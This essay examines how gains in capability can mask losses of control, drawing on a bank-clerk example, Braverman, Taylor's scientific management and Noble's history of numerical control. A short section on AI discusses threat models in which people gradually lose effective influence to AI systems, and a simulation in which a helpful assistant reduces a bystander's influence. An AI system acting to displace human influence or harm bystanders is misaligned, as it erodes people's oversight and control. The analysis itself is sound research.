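# Gaining Ability While Losing Control: Precedents from Work, Consumption and Platforms, and What They Suggest About AI

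## What it means to gain ability and lose control

People often become able to do more while losing some say over what they do. A new machine lets a worker make more goods, higher pay lets a household buy more, and a website lets a small trader reach customers in other countries. Meanwhile, an employer, a manufacturer or the website's owner starts making decisions that others used to make. Labour historians, economists and political theorists have studied this pattern, and writers on artificial intelligence have recently taken it up.

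In an invented example, a bank clerk handles 20 complaints a day about overdraft fees. If a customer's wages came in a day late, she can use her own judgement to cancel the £30 fee. Then the bank installs a system that finds the account history, works out what the customer owes and drafts the letter. She now closes 40 cases a day, but the new screen has no button for cancelling a fee. The customer with the late wages has to pay the £30, and the clerk can only apologise.

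### Capability and control

Capability means what a person can do or obtain with their skills, tools and income. Control means a person's say over how they do a task, over the rules and terms they work or buy under, or over what an organisation produces and why. The clerk's capability to close cases has doubled, but her control has shrunk.

The economist Amartya Sen used the word capability in a stricter sense, which includes a person's freedom to choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* illustrates this with one person who fasts and another who starves. Their bodies may be in the same state, but only the one who fasts chose not to eat. Capability in the plain sense leaves out choice, so the clerk's 40 cases count regardless of who decided their outcomes.

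A clerk who has not cancelled a fee for a year still has less freedom once she loses the button for doing so, though she may be hardly worse off. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, distinguished how much freedom a person has from how much it adds to their well-being. He was objecting to standard consumer theory, which values a shopper's freedom only by the best bundle of goods they can afford. In that theory, shoppers lose nothing if every other bundle is taken away, and by the same reasoning the clerk loses nothing when the button is removed.

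Suppose the clerk now has a kindly manager who will cancel any fee she asks about. Every customer still gets the outcome the clerk wants. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, a philosopher's defence of Sen, argued that a person is free on some question only if things turn out as they prefer because they prefer it, and not because someone more powerful happens to be well disposed. By that standard the clerk has still lost something, because she depends on a favour, and the fee will stand once a less obliging manager takes over.

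A person can keep control without doing everything in person. Sen's example was an unconscious patient whose doctors follow the patient's known wishes about treatment, so the patient's preference still decides. Pettit added arrangements that run without the person's attention, so long as the person would step in and change them if they stopped producing the wanted result. In practice, whether someone who delegates a decision keeps control depends on whether they can take it back. The clerk who lets the system draft her letters keeps control if she can rewrite a draft or switch the drafting off.

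Political theorists make a related distinction between power to do something and power over somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces "power to" back to Thomas Hobbes, who defined power as a person's present means of obtaining some future good. For "power over" it cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Capability is close to "power to". But a person can lose control without anyone else gaining power over them. If the software supplier left out the button for cancelling a fee, for example, nobody at the bank could cancel one any more, not even the chief executive.

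Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make the same point about AI, that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition is wider, since achieving goals is largely a matter of capability. The clerk now achieves more goals but sets fewer of them. They also advise always asking who is in control and at what level, which applies here too. The bank as a whole may be more in control than ever, because every branch now applies the same fee in the same way.

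Even a careful list of what people can do would not show who makes the decisions. Robeyns (2017) concluded in *Critiques and Debates* that the capability approach, the method of judging lives and societies that grew out of Sen's work, does not commit its users to any particular account of power. They have to add one and defend it.

### Four kinds of control

**Control over the task** is the most familiar kind. A long-running British survey asks employees how much influence they have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and the quality standards they work to. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?* (Gallie, Felstead and colleagues) averages the four answers into a single score for task discretion. The clerk's score would probably drop, but not to the minimum, since she may still choose which case to open next. Harry Braverman's argument that managers gain control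 by separating the planning of work from its execution is mainly about control over the task.

**Control over the rules and terms** is the power to set the fee at £30, decide when it applies, and fix the clerk's hours and targets. For the customer, it also covers the small print of the account. Formal channels for airing views are a poor guide to how much of this control employees have. In the 2024 round of the British survey, 74% of employees said their employer held meetings where staff could express their views, but 28% thought they could influence decisions that affected their work. The two kinds of control also matter for different reasons. Gallie et al. (2017) found that task discretion improves commitment and well-being mostly directly, because people value running their own work, while a say in the wider organisation helps more by improving working conditions.

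**Control over what an organisation produces and why** means having a say in its purposes. A branch could exist to see customers through a bad month, collect fees or sell loans. The clerk may never have had any say in that. In that case, the new system cannot have taken it from her, and critics would be wrong to blame the software for her lack of it.

**Control over whether to refuse or leave** often determines how much the other kinds are worth. If the clerk can easily move to a bank that still trusts its clerks, her employer has a reason to listen to her. If every bank has bought the same software, she can't regain that trust by resigning. Similarly, the customer is free to close the account, but doing so helps only if another bank would have let the £30 go.

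### Absolute and relative loss

The missing button is an absolute loss, because the clerk decides less than she did. In a relative loss, a person decides as much as before, but others decide more. Suppose the clerk keeps her button. Before the new system, the bank made 5,000 decisions a month about fees in her region, and 1,000 of them were clerks cancelling a fee. Afterwards the clerks still cancel 1,000 a month, but head office can reprice every account overnight and makes 499,000 decisions of its own, so the clerks' share falls from 20% to 0.2%.

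A relative loss matters to the extent that other people's new decisions affect the same outcomes as your own. If head office's new decisions concern things the clerks never influenced, one can fairly object that nobody has taken anything from them. But if the repricing changes what their customers pay, a £30 fee that a clerk cancels may come back the next night as a higher monthly charge.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses "relative" and "absolute" a little differently. In its relative case, people stay wealthy while their influence over the economy shrinks compared with that of AI systems. In its absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs, so their capability collapses too. The clerk's loss of her button is absolute only in the plainer sense that she has less say than before, in a job that is otherwise comfortable.

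### Masking

Masking happens when a real gain in capability makes a real loss of control harder to notice or contest. Without a real gain there is only a false promise, and the gain must itself help hide the loss. At the bank, the monthly report might show that closed cases have doubled but leave out the fees that a clerk would once have cancelled. A clerk who does notice might have to explain to colleagues why she is complaining about a system that plainly works. Nobody need have planned this, although concealment can suit the powerful. The political theorist Steven Lukes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that power works better when its workings are hidden.

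A knowing trade can look the same from outside. Suppose the bank tells its staff beforehand that it will remove the button, and the staff argue about it but accept in return for a 5% pay rise. The bargain may be good or poor, but they knew what they were giving up. In a plain loss, no gain hides the loss. If the bank keeps the old system and deletes the button, the clerk still closes 20 cases a day but has less say over each, and she would quickly notice.

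Real cases can combine a knowing trade with a hidden loss. The staff might knowingly give up the button for 5% without realising that the new system also times them to the second. One way to test for masking is to consider how the clerks would have reacted if the bank had speeded up the work in January and deleted the button in July. If they would have protested in July, the extra speed probably helped hide the loss, but if they would not have minded much, it hid nothing. We can seldom observe both versions of events, so masking is harder to establish than either the gain or the loss.

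### Four questions, and who the winners are

Four questions separate masking from its lookalikes:

1. What ability did people gain, and who gained it?
2. What control did people lose, and who lost it?
3. Did the same change cause both?
4. Did the gain hide the loss?

In the bank's case, the third answer is less obvious than it looks. The gain and the loss came in the same installation, but the speed came from finding records and drafting letters, and a programmer could have left the button where it was. People face a trade-off when a gain depends on a loss, but if someone has merely bundled the two, people could have the gain without the loss.

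The "who" in the first two questions matters because an average can hide who gains and who loses. Suppose 100 customers complain in a month, and the new system saves each ten minutes, which they value at £2. Five of them had late wages, and the clerk would once have cancelled their £30 fees. In total, the customers gain £200 in time and lose £150 in fees, so the average customer is 50p better off. But 95 of them are £2 better off and five are £28 worse off. The average also leaves out the clerk, who has lost a power she used on behalf of those five, and the bank, which gets twice the casework for one wage.

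*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies a split of this kind in a simulation. Three agents share a grid of squares with walls and movable boxes: a user, an assistant that learns to help the user, and a bystander with its own goals. The paper scores each agent's influence as $I(A; S_H \mid S_0 = s)$, the mutual information between the agent's actions $A$ over the next $H$ steps and the state $S_H$ of the world at the end of them, given the starting state $s$. The score measures how much knowing an agent's actions would reveal about the final state. An agent whose every move leads to the same result scores zero, even if that result is pleasant, so the score is closer to a measure of control than of good fortune.

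They then compared the bystander's score under the trained assistant with its score under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts. The assistant's training did not take the bystander into account. The rate varied a great deal with the objective the researchers gave the assistant, even on identical layouts, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage. Unlike people, the simulated bystanders could not adapt or complain, so the percentages are weak evidence about offices or banks. The experiment does show that helping one party can reduce another party's influence without anyone intending it.

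The same person can also gain in one role and lose in another. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compared four older kinds of software that acted on users' behalf and found that individual results and the collective ability to challenge the rules can move in opposite directions. For example, a customer may be glad to get a letter faster but, as a member of the public, have nobody left to argue with about fees.

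### Why people ask this about AI

A calculator does the sum but leaves its user to decide what to calculate. An AI system can also do some of the deciding, so accepting its help may mean handing over decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence over economies, cultures and states. They expect growth and apparent prosperity along the way, "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar outcome in which people remain numerous and well off, and may even keep their formal authority, after permanently losing their effective influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) contains a possible route to this outcome, in which more efficient teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone, even if what the teams produce reflects human values less well. These are arguments about what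 may happen, and much of the evidence on how such exchanges turn out comes from older tools, jobs and markets, where people have had decades to find out what they gave up.

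## How splitting planning from doing moved control to managers

In the nineteenth century, many skilled factory workers decided for themselves how to do a job because their employers did not know how to do it. *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (Braverman, 1974) gives the best-known account of how managers took over those decisions. Harry Braverman had trained as a coppersmith and worked in a naval shipyard and steel plants. He later helped run two publishing houses, where he twice went through the change to computerised office systems. He was also a Marxist, and he meant the book to update Marx's analysis of factory work.

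### What an employer buys

A firm that buys a ton of copper knows what it will get, but if it hires a coppersmith for a day, how much he produces depends on his skill, his mood and whether he thinks the pay is fair. Following Marx, Braverman distinguished "labour power", a person's ability to work, from labour, the work the person actually does. The employer pays only for labour power and still has to turn it into as much work as possible, and the worker has little reason to help.

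Early employers often avoided the difficulty by paying for finished goods. Cloth merchants sent materials out to people's homes, and mine owners made contracts with gangs. Even around 1870, a skilled British factory worker might hire and pay his own assistants. But materials went missing, quality varied, and merchants could not change how people worked. Bringing workers under one roof let employers set hours and forbid talking, but workers still chose their own methods.

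Braverman thought managers could also take over the methods because people, unlike spiders building webs, can divide a job so that one person plans it and another carries it out. He called this the separation of conception from execution.

Breaking a job into steps does not by itself take control from the worker. Braverman gives the example of a tinsmith making a large batch of funnels. He marks out the whole batch from one pattern, then cuts it, rolls it and solders it, because this is quicker than finishing the funnels one by one. He still controls the whole process. He loses that control when an employer permanently gives the cutting to one person and the rolling to another. Braverman thought that most of the time saved came from breaking up the process, and that dividing the steps among different people saved some more. If so, workers could have had much of the extra speed without losing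 control.

### Babbage's principle

Adam Smith had explained that a workshop makes more pins if it splits the job into about eighteen operations, because each worker gets quicker, nobody wastes time changing tasks, and people invent machines to help. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), the English mathematician Charles Babbage added that dividing the work among different people also lets employers buy exactly the skill and strength each step needs. Somebody who makes the whole pin must be skilled enough for the hardest step, and the employer pays for that skill even while the worker does the easy ones.

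The economist John R. Commons counted more than thirty specialties and twenty rates of pay, from 16 to 50 cents an hour, in early twentieth-century American meatpacking. The man who split the backbone with an axe earned 50 cents, while the man who pulled off the tail earned 20. The table uses wages from that range and invented hours for a packing house that needs 100 hours of labour a day.

| Work | Hours | All-round butchers at 50 cents | Lowest rate that will do |
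|---|---|---|---|
| Delicate cutting | 10 | $5.00 | $5.00 (at 50 cents) |
| Ordinary cutting | 30 | $15.00 | $7.50 (at 25 cents) |
| Pulling, carrying, washing | 60 | $30.00 | $10.80 (at 18 cents) |
| Total | 100 | $50.00 | $23.30 |

Replacing ten butchers with one skilled cutter and nine lower-paid men, all working ten-hour days, cuts the wage bill by 53%, although nobody works any faster. Employing only all-round craftsmen to make pins would also have more than doubled the labour cost, according to Babbage's figures.

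A farmhand who leaves a worse-paid job to carry meat for 18 cents is better off, but nine butchers have lost their trade. The newcomers make fewer decisions than the butchers did, and their employer can easily replace them if they complain. An owner could make this change without caring about control, because the saving on wages is reason enough.

### Taylor's three principles

Managers who hired cheap labour still depended on whoever knew how to do the work well. Frederick Taylor, a trained patternmaker and machinist, became boss of a gang of machinists at the Midvale Steel Works. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) recalled that when he was a foreman, his workmen together had ten times his own knowledge and skill. He also estimated that the machinists had agreed to produce about a third of what they could.

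Taylor fought the machinists for two or three years over how much they produced. He laid men off and trained labourers to replace them, but the labourers also began to limit their output, so he halved their piece rate. He fined men for broken machines whether or not they were to blame. Yet he thought the machinists were acting sensibly, because their employer would cut the price per piece if they produced more. He told them that in their place he would hold back too.

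His remedy became known as scientific management, and Braverman reduced it to three principles. The first is that managers collect what the workers know. At Midvale, Taylor started metal-cutting experiments that lasted 26 years and used more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He studied twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal, the depth of the cut and the speed of the machine, and put the results onto a slide rule that gave the best combination for each job. The machinists then had to follow instructions based on his results rather than their own experience.

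Managers then keep the knowledge, and the planning that depends on it, to themselves. Taylor wanted "all possible brain work" moved from the shop to a planning department. He told a committee of the US House of Representatives that workers had the brains to study their own work but neither the time nor the money. He had no doubt that bricklayers had thought of his colleague Frank Gilbreth's improved methods many times in 4,000 years, but he said workers kept such discoveries to themselves. On this account, workers didn't do the planning because nobody would pay them for it and they had little to gain from sharing the results.

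Finally, managers use what they know to prescribe each step. The planning department writes out the method and time allowed for each job at least a day ahead. The clerk in the earlier example, who lost the button for cancelling a fee, could still see that the customer deserved a refund. Braverman expected Taylor's workers to lose even that kind of understanding, because the reasons for their instructions stayed in the planning office.

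### The pig-iron handler

Taylor's favourite example was a job that needed no craft knowledge. At Bethlehem Steel, 75 men were carrying blocks of crude iron, called pigs, up a plank and into railway wagons. Each pig weighed about 92 pounds. Taylor wrote that the men loaded an average of 12½ long tons (of 2,240 pounds) each per day, and that he calculated a first-class man could load 47 or 48. He picked out a thrifty labourer, whom he called Schmidt, and offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15. A man with a watch told Schmidt when to lift, walk and sit down. By half past five Schmidt had loaded 47½ tons, and he kept up that pace for three years.

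Schmidt would have to go up the plank more than 1,150 times a day instead of about 300. His output nearly quadrupled and his pay rose by 61%, so the company's labour cost per ton fell from about 9.2 cents to 3.9 cents. He could buy more but had no say over when he rested.

This looks more like a knowing trade than masking, at least as far as control goes, because Taylor told Schmidt to do exactly as he was told, with "no back talk". If anything was hidden, it was the effort, since Taylor defended his rough way of talking to Schmidt as effective in "fixing his attention on the high wages which he wants" and away from work he might otherwise have thought impossibly hard.

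The other men in the gang had less to gain. By Taylor's count, only one in eight could physically load that much, and he doubted that workers left to themselves would ever have got rid of the other seven. According to Braverman, employers also usually cut the extra pay once the faster pace had become normal, and many workers ended up earning little more than the local rate for much harder work.

Historians have reason to doubt Taylor's whole story about Schmidt. *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations* (Wrege and Hodgetts, 2000), which relies almost entirely on primary sources, concludes that the anecdote is wrong. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Scientific Management* calls it "partially fabricated" and gives Schmidt's real name as Henry Noll. According to a published *Letter to the Editor*, the man who compiled Taylor's book from his talks and papers also embellished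 the story, "in the manner of a reporter adding color to a dull story". Taylor had already responded to doubts about the 47½ tons in a footnote citing his experiments on heavy labour.

The figures are therefore poor evidence that scientific management made labourers more productive or better paid. But Taylor used the story to win managers over, so it is much better evidence of what he wanted them to do.

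### The office

Office work can be split up in this way too, even though clerks work with their heads. Babbage had described a case from the French Revolution, when Prony had to produce mathematical tables for the new decimal system. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people turned them into numbers, and 60 to 80 others only added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more.

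William Henry Leffingwell, who promoted Taylor's methods for offices, reported in 1917 on their use at the Curtis Publishing Company, which ran a large mail-order business. Managers reorganised how clerks opened mail, and a clerk who had handled 100 pieces an hour then handled 500. They also standardised more than 500 other clerical operations.

As with the pig iron, the figure comes from a promoter. Leffingwell also wrote that one clerk had doubled their output merely because someone rearranged the desk, which Braverman attributed to close and frightening supervision. Such supervision may also explain part of the gain at Curtis. To that extent, the clerks were working harder out of fear rather than becoming more capable through a better method.

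Braverman described the corresponding loss in large offices generally, not at Curtis in particular. A bookkeeper with a few assistants used to follow a customer's order from the morning post to the company's accounts, and could see how the business was doing. In a large office, one clerk opens the envelope, another checks the customer's credit, another types the invoice and another works out the discount. The clerks no longer see the whole process or the policies behind it, and someone more senior handles anything that requires interpreting a policy.

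Some workers found small ways to push back. When managers fitted typewriters with counters and paid by the stroke, typists stopped using the tabulator key and pressed the space bar repeatedly instead, which managers took some time to notice.

The split often hurt some people and benefited others. Braverman argued that growth could "mask" a long decline in skill by creating new jobs and promotions. Expanding industries drew in farm people who had never known the old craft and accepted the new jobs as they were, while some existing workers were promoted to foremen or planners. Over a few generations, people came to call a few weeks' training a skill.

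The French sociologist Michel Crozier took a kinder view of the same growth. France had 900,000 office workers in 1920 and 1.92 million in 1962. By 1962 there were probably about 350,000 supervisors and 250,000 highly qualified staff, together as many as the 600,000 male office workers of 1920. The 650,000 women new to offices would have been labourers, seamstresses or maids thirty years earlier, and Crozier thought even a deadening office job might be a promotion for them. Braverman accused him of treating women as workers for whom any job was good enough. Both could be right, because the job had lost much of its content but the women who took it had still gained. A former maid could not miss a bookkeeper's view of the firm because she had never had it, but she might have had it if the firm had organised the work differently.

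### When average skill rises

By the time Braverman wrote, most people who studied work thought it was becoming more skilled. In chapter 20 he agreed that this was true on average, because production used far more scientific knowledge than before. But he thought the average was misleading, and compared it to a statistician with one foot in the fire and the other in ice water saying that on average he is comfortable. If engineers and managers gain more command over the work than everyone else loses, the average rises even though most people are worse off.

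In a hypothetical firm, 100 people each trained for four years. After a reorganisation, 65 of the jobs need one year of training, and the other 35, for engineers, technicians and managers, need ten. Average training rises from 4 years to 4.15, although most of the jobs need three years less. The average rises only because the highly trained minority is so large. If only five jobs needed ten years and the other 95 needed one, it would fall to 1.45. Braverman was therefore on firmer ground with scientific knowledge, much of which engineers had built into the machines, than with years of training per person. In both versions of the example the median worker goes from four years to one, so the median is a better guide than the average in sociologists' statistical tests of deskilling.

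Braverman thought that workers lost skill absolutely, because nothing adequate replaced their craft, and lost even more relative to the growing knowledge of managers and engineers. He also distrusted the official evidence that skill was rising. In the 1930s a US census official created a separate category, later called "semi-skilled", for labourers who tended machines. The official then applied it to censuses back to 1900, so skill appeared to rise wherever machinery spread. Few people can now harness a team of horses, but a man who drove one counted as unskilled, while a lorry driver counted as semi-skilled.

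That complaint is fair, but it also creates a problem for Braverman's argument. Handling horses was a common ability when the country was full of farms and is rare today, so what counts as a skill depends partly on what other people can do. This makes a loss of skill over seventy years as hard to measure as a gain.

### Objections and replies

Critics have accused Braverman of romanticising craft work. He expected this and wrote that he had always been a modernizer and felt nostalgia only for "an age that has not yet come into being". In a 1975 talk, he pointed out that a single machine now turned coils of wire into finished pins, so there was no longer any reason to divide the work as Smith had described. A group of workers could share the designing, running and repairing of such machines.

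This explains Braverman's motives but leaves his comparison unclear. A coppersmith who became a machine-minder lost a great deal, but many other people had never had a craft to lose. In 1900, farm labourers and a few farm foremen made up 17.7% of working Americans. Braverman replied that many of them knew the whole business of farming, but accepted that this was not true of many cotton and fruit pickers. The loss of control he described was real for people with a trade but much smaller for those without one.

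Critics have also faulted Braverman for deliberately confining the book to how employers organised work and leaving out what workers thought and did about it. His own material suggests that this omission matters. Taylor's machinists resisted him for years, and in 1969 almost half of Chrysler's workers did not complete their first ninety days. In 1972, workers went on strike at a General Motors plant in Lordstown, Ohio, where a speeded-up assembly line allowed each of them 36 seconds per car. These workers understood what their jobs were like, and their employers had to take account of it. If workers can slow or change a manager's plans, we cannot infer the outcome from the plans alone. Michael Burawoy later asked the opposite question, why workers cooperate as much as they do.

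Managers sometimes prefer to leave workers some discretion. In *Industry and Labour* (1977), the economist Andrew Friedman contrasted direct control with what he called "responsible autonomy", where managers give workers some freedom and status in the hope that they will use it for the firm's benefit. He expected firms to offer this mostly to workers who were hard to replace.

Braverman dismissed such schemes, comparing them to baking mixes from which the manufacturer has removed the powdered egg so that the buyer can enjoy adding a fresh one. His example was a bank in Richmond, Indiana, whose tellers took on other routine tasks when the counter was quiet. One teller said the job had become more interesting, but meanwhile the bank cut its staff from 123 to 104. His criticism fits that case, but some teams do set their own pace and methods. They have gained control over the task even if head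 office still decides how many people to employ, and treating every such concession as a disguise would leave no evidence that could count against the theory.

Richard Edwards, in *Contested Terrain* (1979), described other ways to control workers. Under simple control, the boss watches and threatens in person. Under technical control, the machinery sets the pace. Under bureaucratic control, firms rely on written rules, graded jobs and the prospect of promotion. John Bellamy Foster, who wrote the introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's book, replied that these are only variations on the same tendency, with skilled work for a few and degraded work for most. But under bureaucratic control, a firm can take away workers' control without taking away their skill, two things Braverman tended to treat as one. An employee who trains for years and then works by the rule book may be very skilled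 and still have little say in the work.

Employers also probably care more about profit than control. The sociologists Craig Littler and Graeme Salaman argued in 1982 that firms want profit first and worry about control when profit is at risk. In the packing house, dividing the work saves $26.70 a day. If the owner has to spend $30 a day on planners and supervisors to divide it, he would earn more by keeping his butchers and letting them work as they please.

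Braverman would not have disputed that managers seek control for the sake of profit. He wrote that they judge any reform of work by what it does to their costs, and that competition often leaves them no choice. He thought, for example, that once one food retailer had introduced self-service, others could hardly survive without it. But if control is a means to profit, managers will take it only where it is profitable. Braverman called the split between a few highly valued workers and a mass of cheap ones the general law of the capitalist division of labour, but on this view it holds only under certain conditions.

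Adler's *Marx, Machines, and Skill* (1990) even questioned whether Marx had predicted deskilling at all. Marx wrote that modern industry needs a "fully developed individual" who can move between many kinds of work rather than repeat one operation for life. Braverman took this to mean that only the end of capitalism could produce such a worker. Adler pointed out that Marx next discussed technical schools, which were already appearing under capitalism, and the elementary schooling that the Factory Act required. On Adler's reading, Marx may have seen deskilling as a local, temporary reversal within a long rise in skill.

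Adler's distinction between the short and the long run is useful, although what Marx meant does not settle what happened. Skill could rise over a century even though particular groups lost theirs, and a machinist who lost his trade in 1910 did not benefit from a technician being better trained in 1960. Adler also noted that many automated jobs combine demanding training with boredom. The people in them may know more than the old craftsmen did but have fewer decisions to make.

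## Machine tools and the choice of who writes the instructions

Taylor's planning department could write out every step of a job, but a machinist still had to carry it out, and he could work at his own pace when nobody was timing him. After the Second World War, American engineers put the instructions on a tape that ran the machine. The tape could be made by a skilled machinist or by a programmer in an office. Noble (2011) argues in *Forces of Production*, a history first published in 1984, that General Electric, the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) favoured the programmer's method partly because it took control away from the workshop. Wherever both methods could do the same work, factories could have gained the benefits of automation while leaving that control in the workshop.

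### Two ways to make a tape

A machine tool cuts metal into shape. On a lathe the metal spins against a cutting tool, and on a milling machine a spinning cutter moves through the metal. Working by hand, a machinist reads the blueprint and decides the order of the cuts, how fast to spin the metal or cutter, and how quickly to advance the tool. He adjusts these as he goes, because castings are uneven and tools wear down.

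In record-playback, a machinist did all this once while the machine recorded its own movements. Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated a system of this kind in 1947. Small generators on the machine produced electrical signals that shifted as its parts moved, and a magnetic tape recorded the shifts. To make another part, an operator loaded fresh metal and played the tape, and motors moved the machine until its signals matched the recording. A stylus could trace a template for curves while the tape ran.

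In numerical control, nobody had to cut a first part. A programmer studied the blueprint, imagined each cut and wrote it down as numbers. Suppose a part has a rounded corner, a quarter-circle with a radius of 4 inches, and the programmer has to describe it in straight lines. Each line misses the true curve by at most

$$e = R\left(1 - \cos\frac{\theta}{2}\right) \approx \frac{R\theta^2}{8}$$

where $R$ is the radius and $\theta$ is the angle, in radians, that the line covers. To keep the error within a thousandth of an inch, $\theta$ can be no more than about 0.045, so this one corner needs 36 lines. The programmer has to find the end of each line, shift it to allow for the width of the cutter, and punch the results into a tape. An electronic unit then turned the numbers into pulses that moved the machine in tiny steps. MIT later developed a programming language, APT, that let computers do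 much of the arithmetic.

GE's recordings were accurate to a thousandth of an inch, as good as any template-following machine then on sale. The engineers expected to edit out the pauses when the machinist stopped to measure. They also expected to play slow recordings back faster, but had not yet managed to. Numerical control offered similar savings and could also guide a cutter in five directions of movement at once, which no machinist could do by hand. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* finds that the industries most exposed to computerised tools between 1970 and 2010 increased their output per worker and cut production jobs, although union members largely escaped the losses.

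With record-playback, a firm needed a machinist to record the instructions whenever it introduced a new part or changed an old one. Under numerical control, a programmer in the office wrote the instructions instead, and a machinist who spotted a mistake might have to send the tape back. In 1968 Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, found that machinists in British plants kept control of automatic machines, and their old pay, only where the firm used record-playback or some other manual way of programming.

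But under record-playback, the machinists who made the tapes would have kept a good deal of say over the work, while many of the others would have lost their jobs. Holmes's boss called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", because a firm could play one man's tape on many machines and hire cheaper people to load them. It captured more of a worker's knowledge than Taylor's slide rule had. GE's engineers did all the cutting for their recordings and did not tell the union about the project. Kurt Vonnegut, who was a GE publicist at the time, drew on it for his novel *Player Piano* (1952), a warning about automation in general.

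### Why numerical control won

Noble places GE's project in the context of the 1946 strike, which shut the company's plants across the country and won workers a rise of 18½ cents an hour. Lemuel Boulware, who then took charge of labour relations, reportedly told managers that employees had come to believe they were in control, and that the company must reverse this. GE's interest in automation grew in the same period. But the strike alone cannot explain the choice of numerical control, because GE's management first backed record-playback in the years that followed.

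The engineers recalled that visitors to their demonstrations disliked their method of making the tape. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds, cuts and output, and that numerical control put management in charge of them. "Why shouldn't we have control over it?" he asked. Bethlehem Steel, where Taylor had timed the pig-iron handlers half a century earlier, complained to GE that its operators would finish only so many steel rolls a day, whatever managers wanted. GE designed an automatic grinding machine for the company.

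MIT's engineers had similar views. One of their early partners recalled that they preferred law students to trained machinists as operators, because the students would follow the numbers and leave the machine alone. Their final report said the operator did not need to rank above a junior machinist. In 1957 Lieutenant General C. S. Irvine of the Air Force, which paid for MIT's work, told an electronics industry meeting that numerical control would leave judgement to the design engineer alone. Previously, he said, a part had been only as good as the machinist's reading of the drawing.

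Some of these people also simply liked computers. In 1951 Thomas Edwards, an Air Force specialist who oversaw the MIT project, argued that record-playback would be cheaper for machine tools because it needed no high-speed computer, whereas MIT's method required 15,000 commands a minute. He lost the argument. The Air Force had taken over MIT's large Whirlwind computer project the year before and had already invested heavily in digital methods. In 1955 it ordered 63 numerically controlled milling machines and the conversion of 42 older ones, all for its contractors' plants. Jack Rosenberg, who designed one of the control systems, estimated that this brought public spending on the technology to more than $62 million. Record-playback's promoters were mostly small companies and lone inventors, and they had no bulk buyer.

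Noble's evidence about motives is uneven. The MIT report and Irvine's speech date from the time, but many of the GE quotations are recollections from decades later, and before he began, the Air Force had destroyed records he needed. He also meant the book as a contribution to the labour movement. We can safely conclude that several influential people wanted control moved off the shop floor and said so. It is harder to tell how much this motive mattered compared with accuracy, prestige and government money.

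His story about Ford comes closest to separating control from cost. In the late 1960s Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor of toolmakers at Ford's River Rouge works, took a few hours to teach two machinists with no programming experience to write numerical control tapes. They wrote tapes for three typical parts, and Ford's programming office used its computer to write tapes for the same parts. The machinists took a quarter of the time, at a fifth of the cost. If the office's tape had cost $400, the machinists' would have cost $80. Spread over 200 identical parts, the $320 saving is only $1.60 each, but Ford often made a tape to cut a single die.

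Ford let its machinists write all the tapes for straight cuts for the next year and a half. Then, as contract talks approached, the United Auto Workers insisted that the machinists keep the job. Ford refused and ordered Kuhn back to the office's method. Both sets of tapes had made the same parts on the same kind of machine, so a firm could get the same capability whether machinists or the office controlled the tapes. The story rests heavily on Kuhn's own account, and the engineers who opposed him were also defending an expensive system they had built. Managers may have feared that a union in charge of the tapes would demand more money later. If so, they still wanted control, but for profit, as Littler and Salaman would have expected.

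### The General Electric plant at Lynn

GE's aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, tried to run numerically controlled machines with less skilled operators. It set their pay two grades below that of people on conventional lathes, who often did the same work. The operators objected that they still had to watch for bad tapes, uneven castings and worn tools. On a new part, the chance of something going wrong was over 90%. They walked out in October 1964. In January 1965 the union called a plant-wide strike, which lasted 28 days and won them the higher rate.

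Managers then wanted the tape to run the machines 80% of the time. But the machines had dials that let operators override the programmed speeds. Operators needed the dials to make good parts, and they also used them to slow the work down. Unlike the bank clerk with no button for cancelling a fee, they could still change the result. Managers considered locking the dials but never did. Some operators instead did only what the tape required, so the machine produced scrap when a program was wrong.

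By 1968 GE had 52 of these machines, worth over $5 million, and they were holding up engine production. A team of managers concluded that the company had reduced its operators to pushing buttons. The plant began a trial called the Pilot Program, with 21 operators on seven machines. The operators had no foreman and received a 10% bonus. They tested new tapes, tracked down errors and suggested corrections to the programmers. The machines still took their instructions from tapes, so management had given back some control without changing the technology.

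GE ended the trial in 1975 and brought back foremen. A manager called it a failure in a parting note. Noble believed the trial had paid for itself, and he reports that output and quality fell again afterwards. He concluded that GE put its authority above its profits, which follows only if the trial did pay for itself.

### Noble's critics

The book had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology. Part of the disagreement was about whether record-playback was ever a serious rival. The method could reproduce only what a machinist could already do. Any flaw in a template went onto the tape, and the motors added small errors during both recording and playback. GE's version used about two hundred electronic tubes, which put off people who had to keep machines running in a dirty workshop.

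Aircraft makers also had good reason to want more than a machinist could do. ASME's *VAULT // 1958*, a reprinted engineering article, explains that supersonic aircraft and missiles needed great strength at low weight, so manufacturers wanted to cut whole sections from solid metal instead of riveting pieces together. Noble accepted this argument for complex parts but estimated that machinists could handle more than 90% of metalworking jobs. Firms could probably have used either system for those jobs. Record-playback even did well in industrial robotics. The first Unimate robots, which General Motors began buying in 1961, learned spot welding and spray-painting from a worker who moved the arm through the motions. Robot movements were too hard to describe mathematically at the time, so managers put up with shop-floor programming when it was the practical choice.

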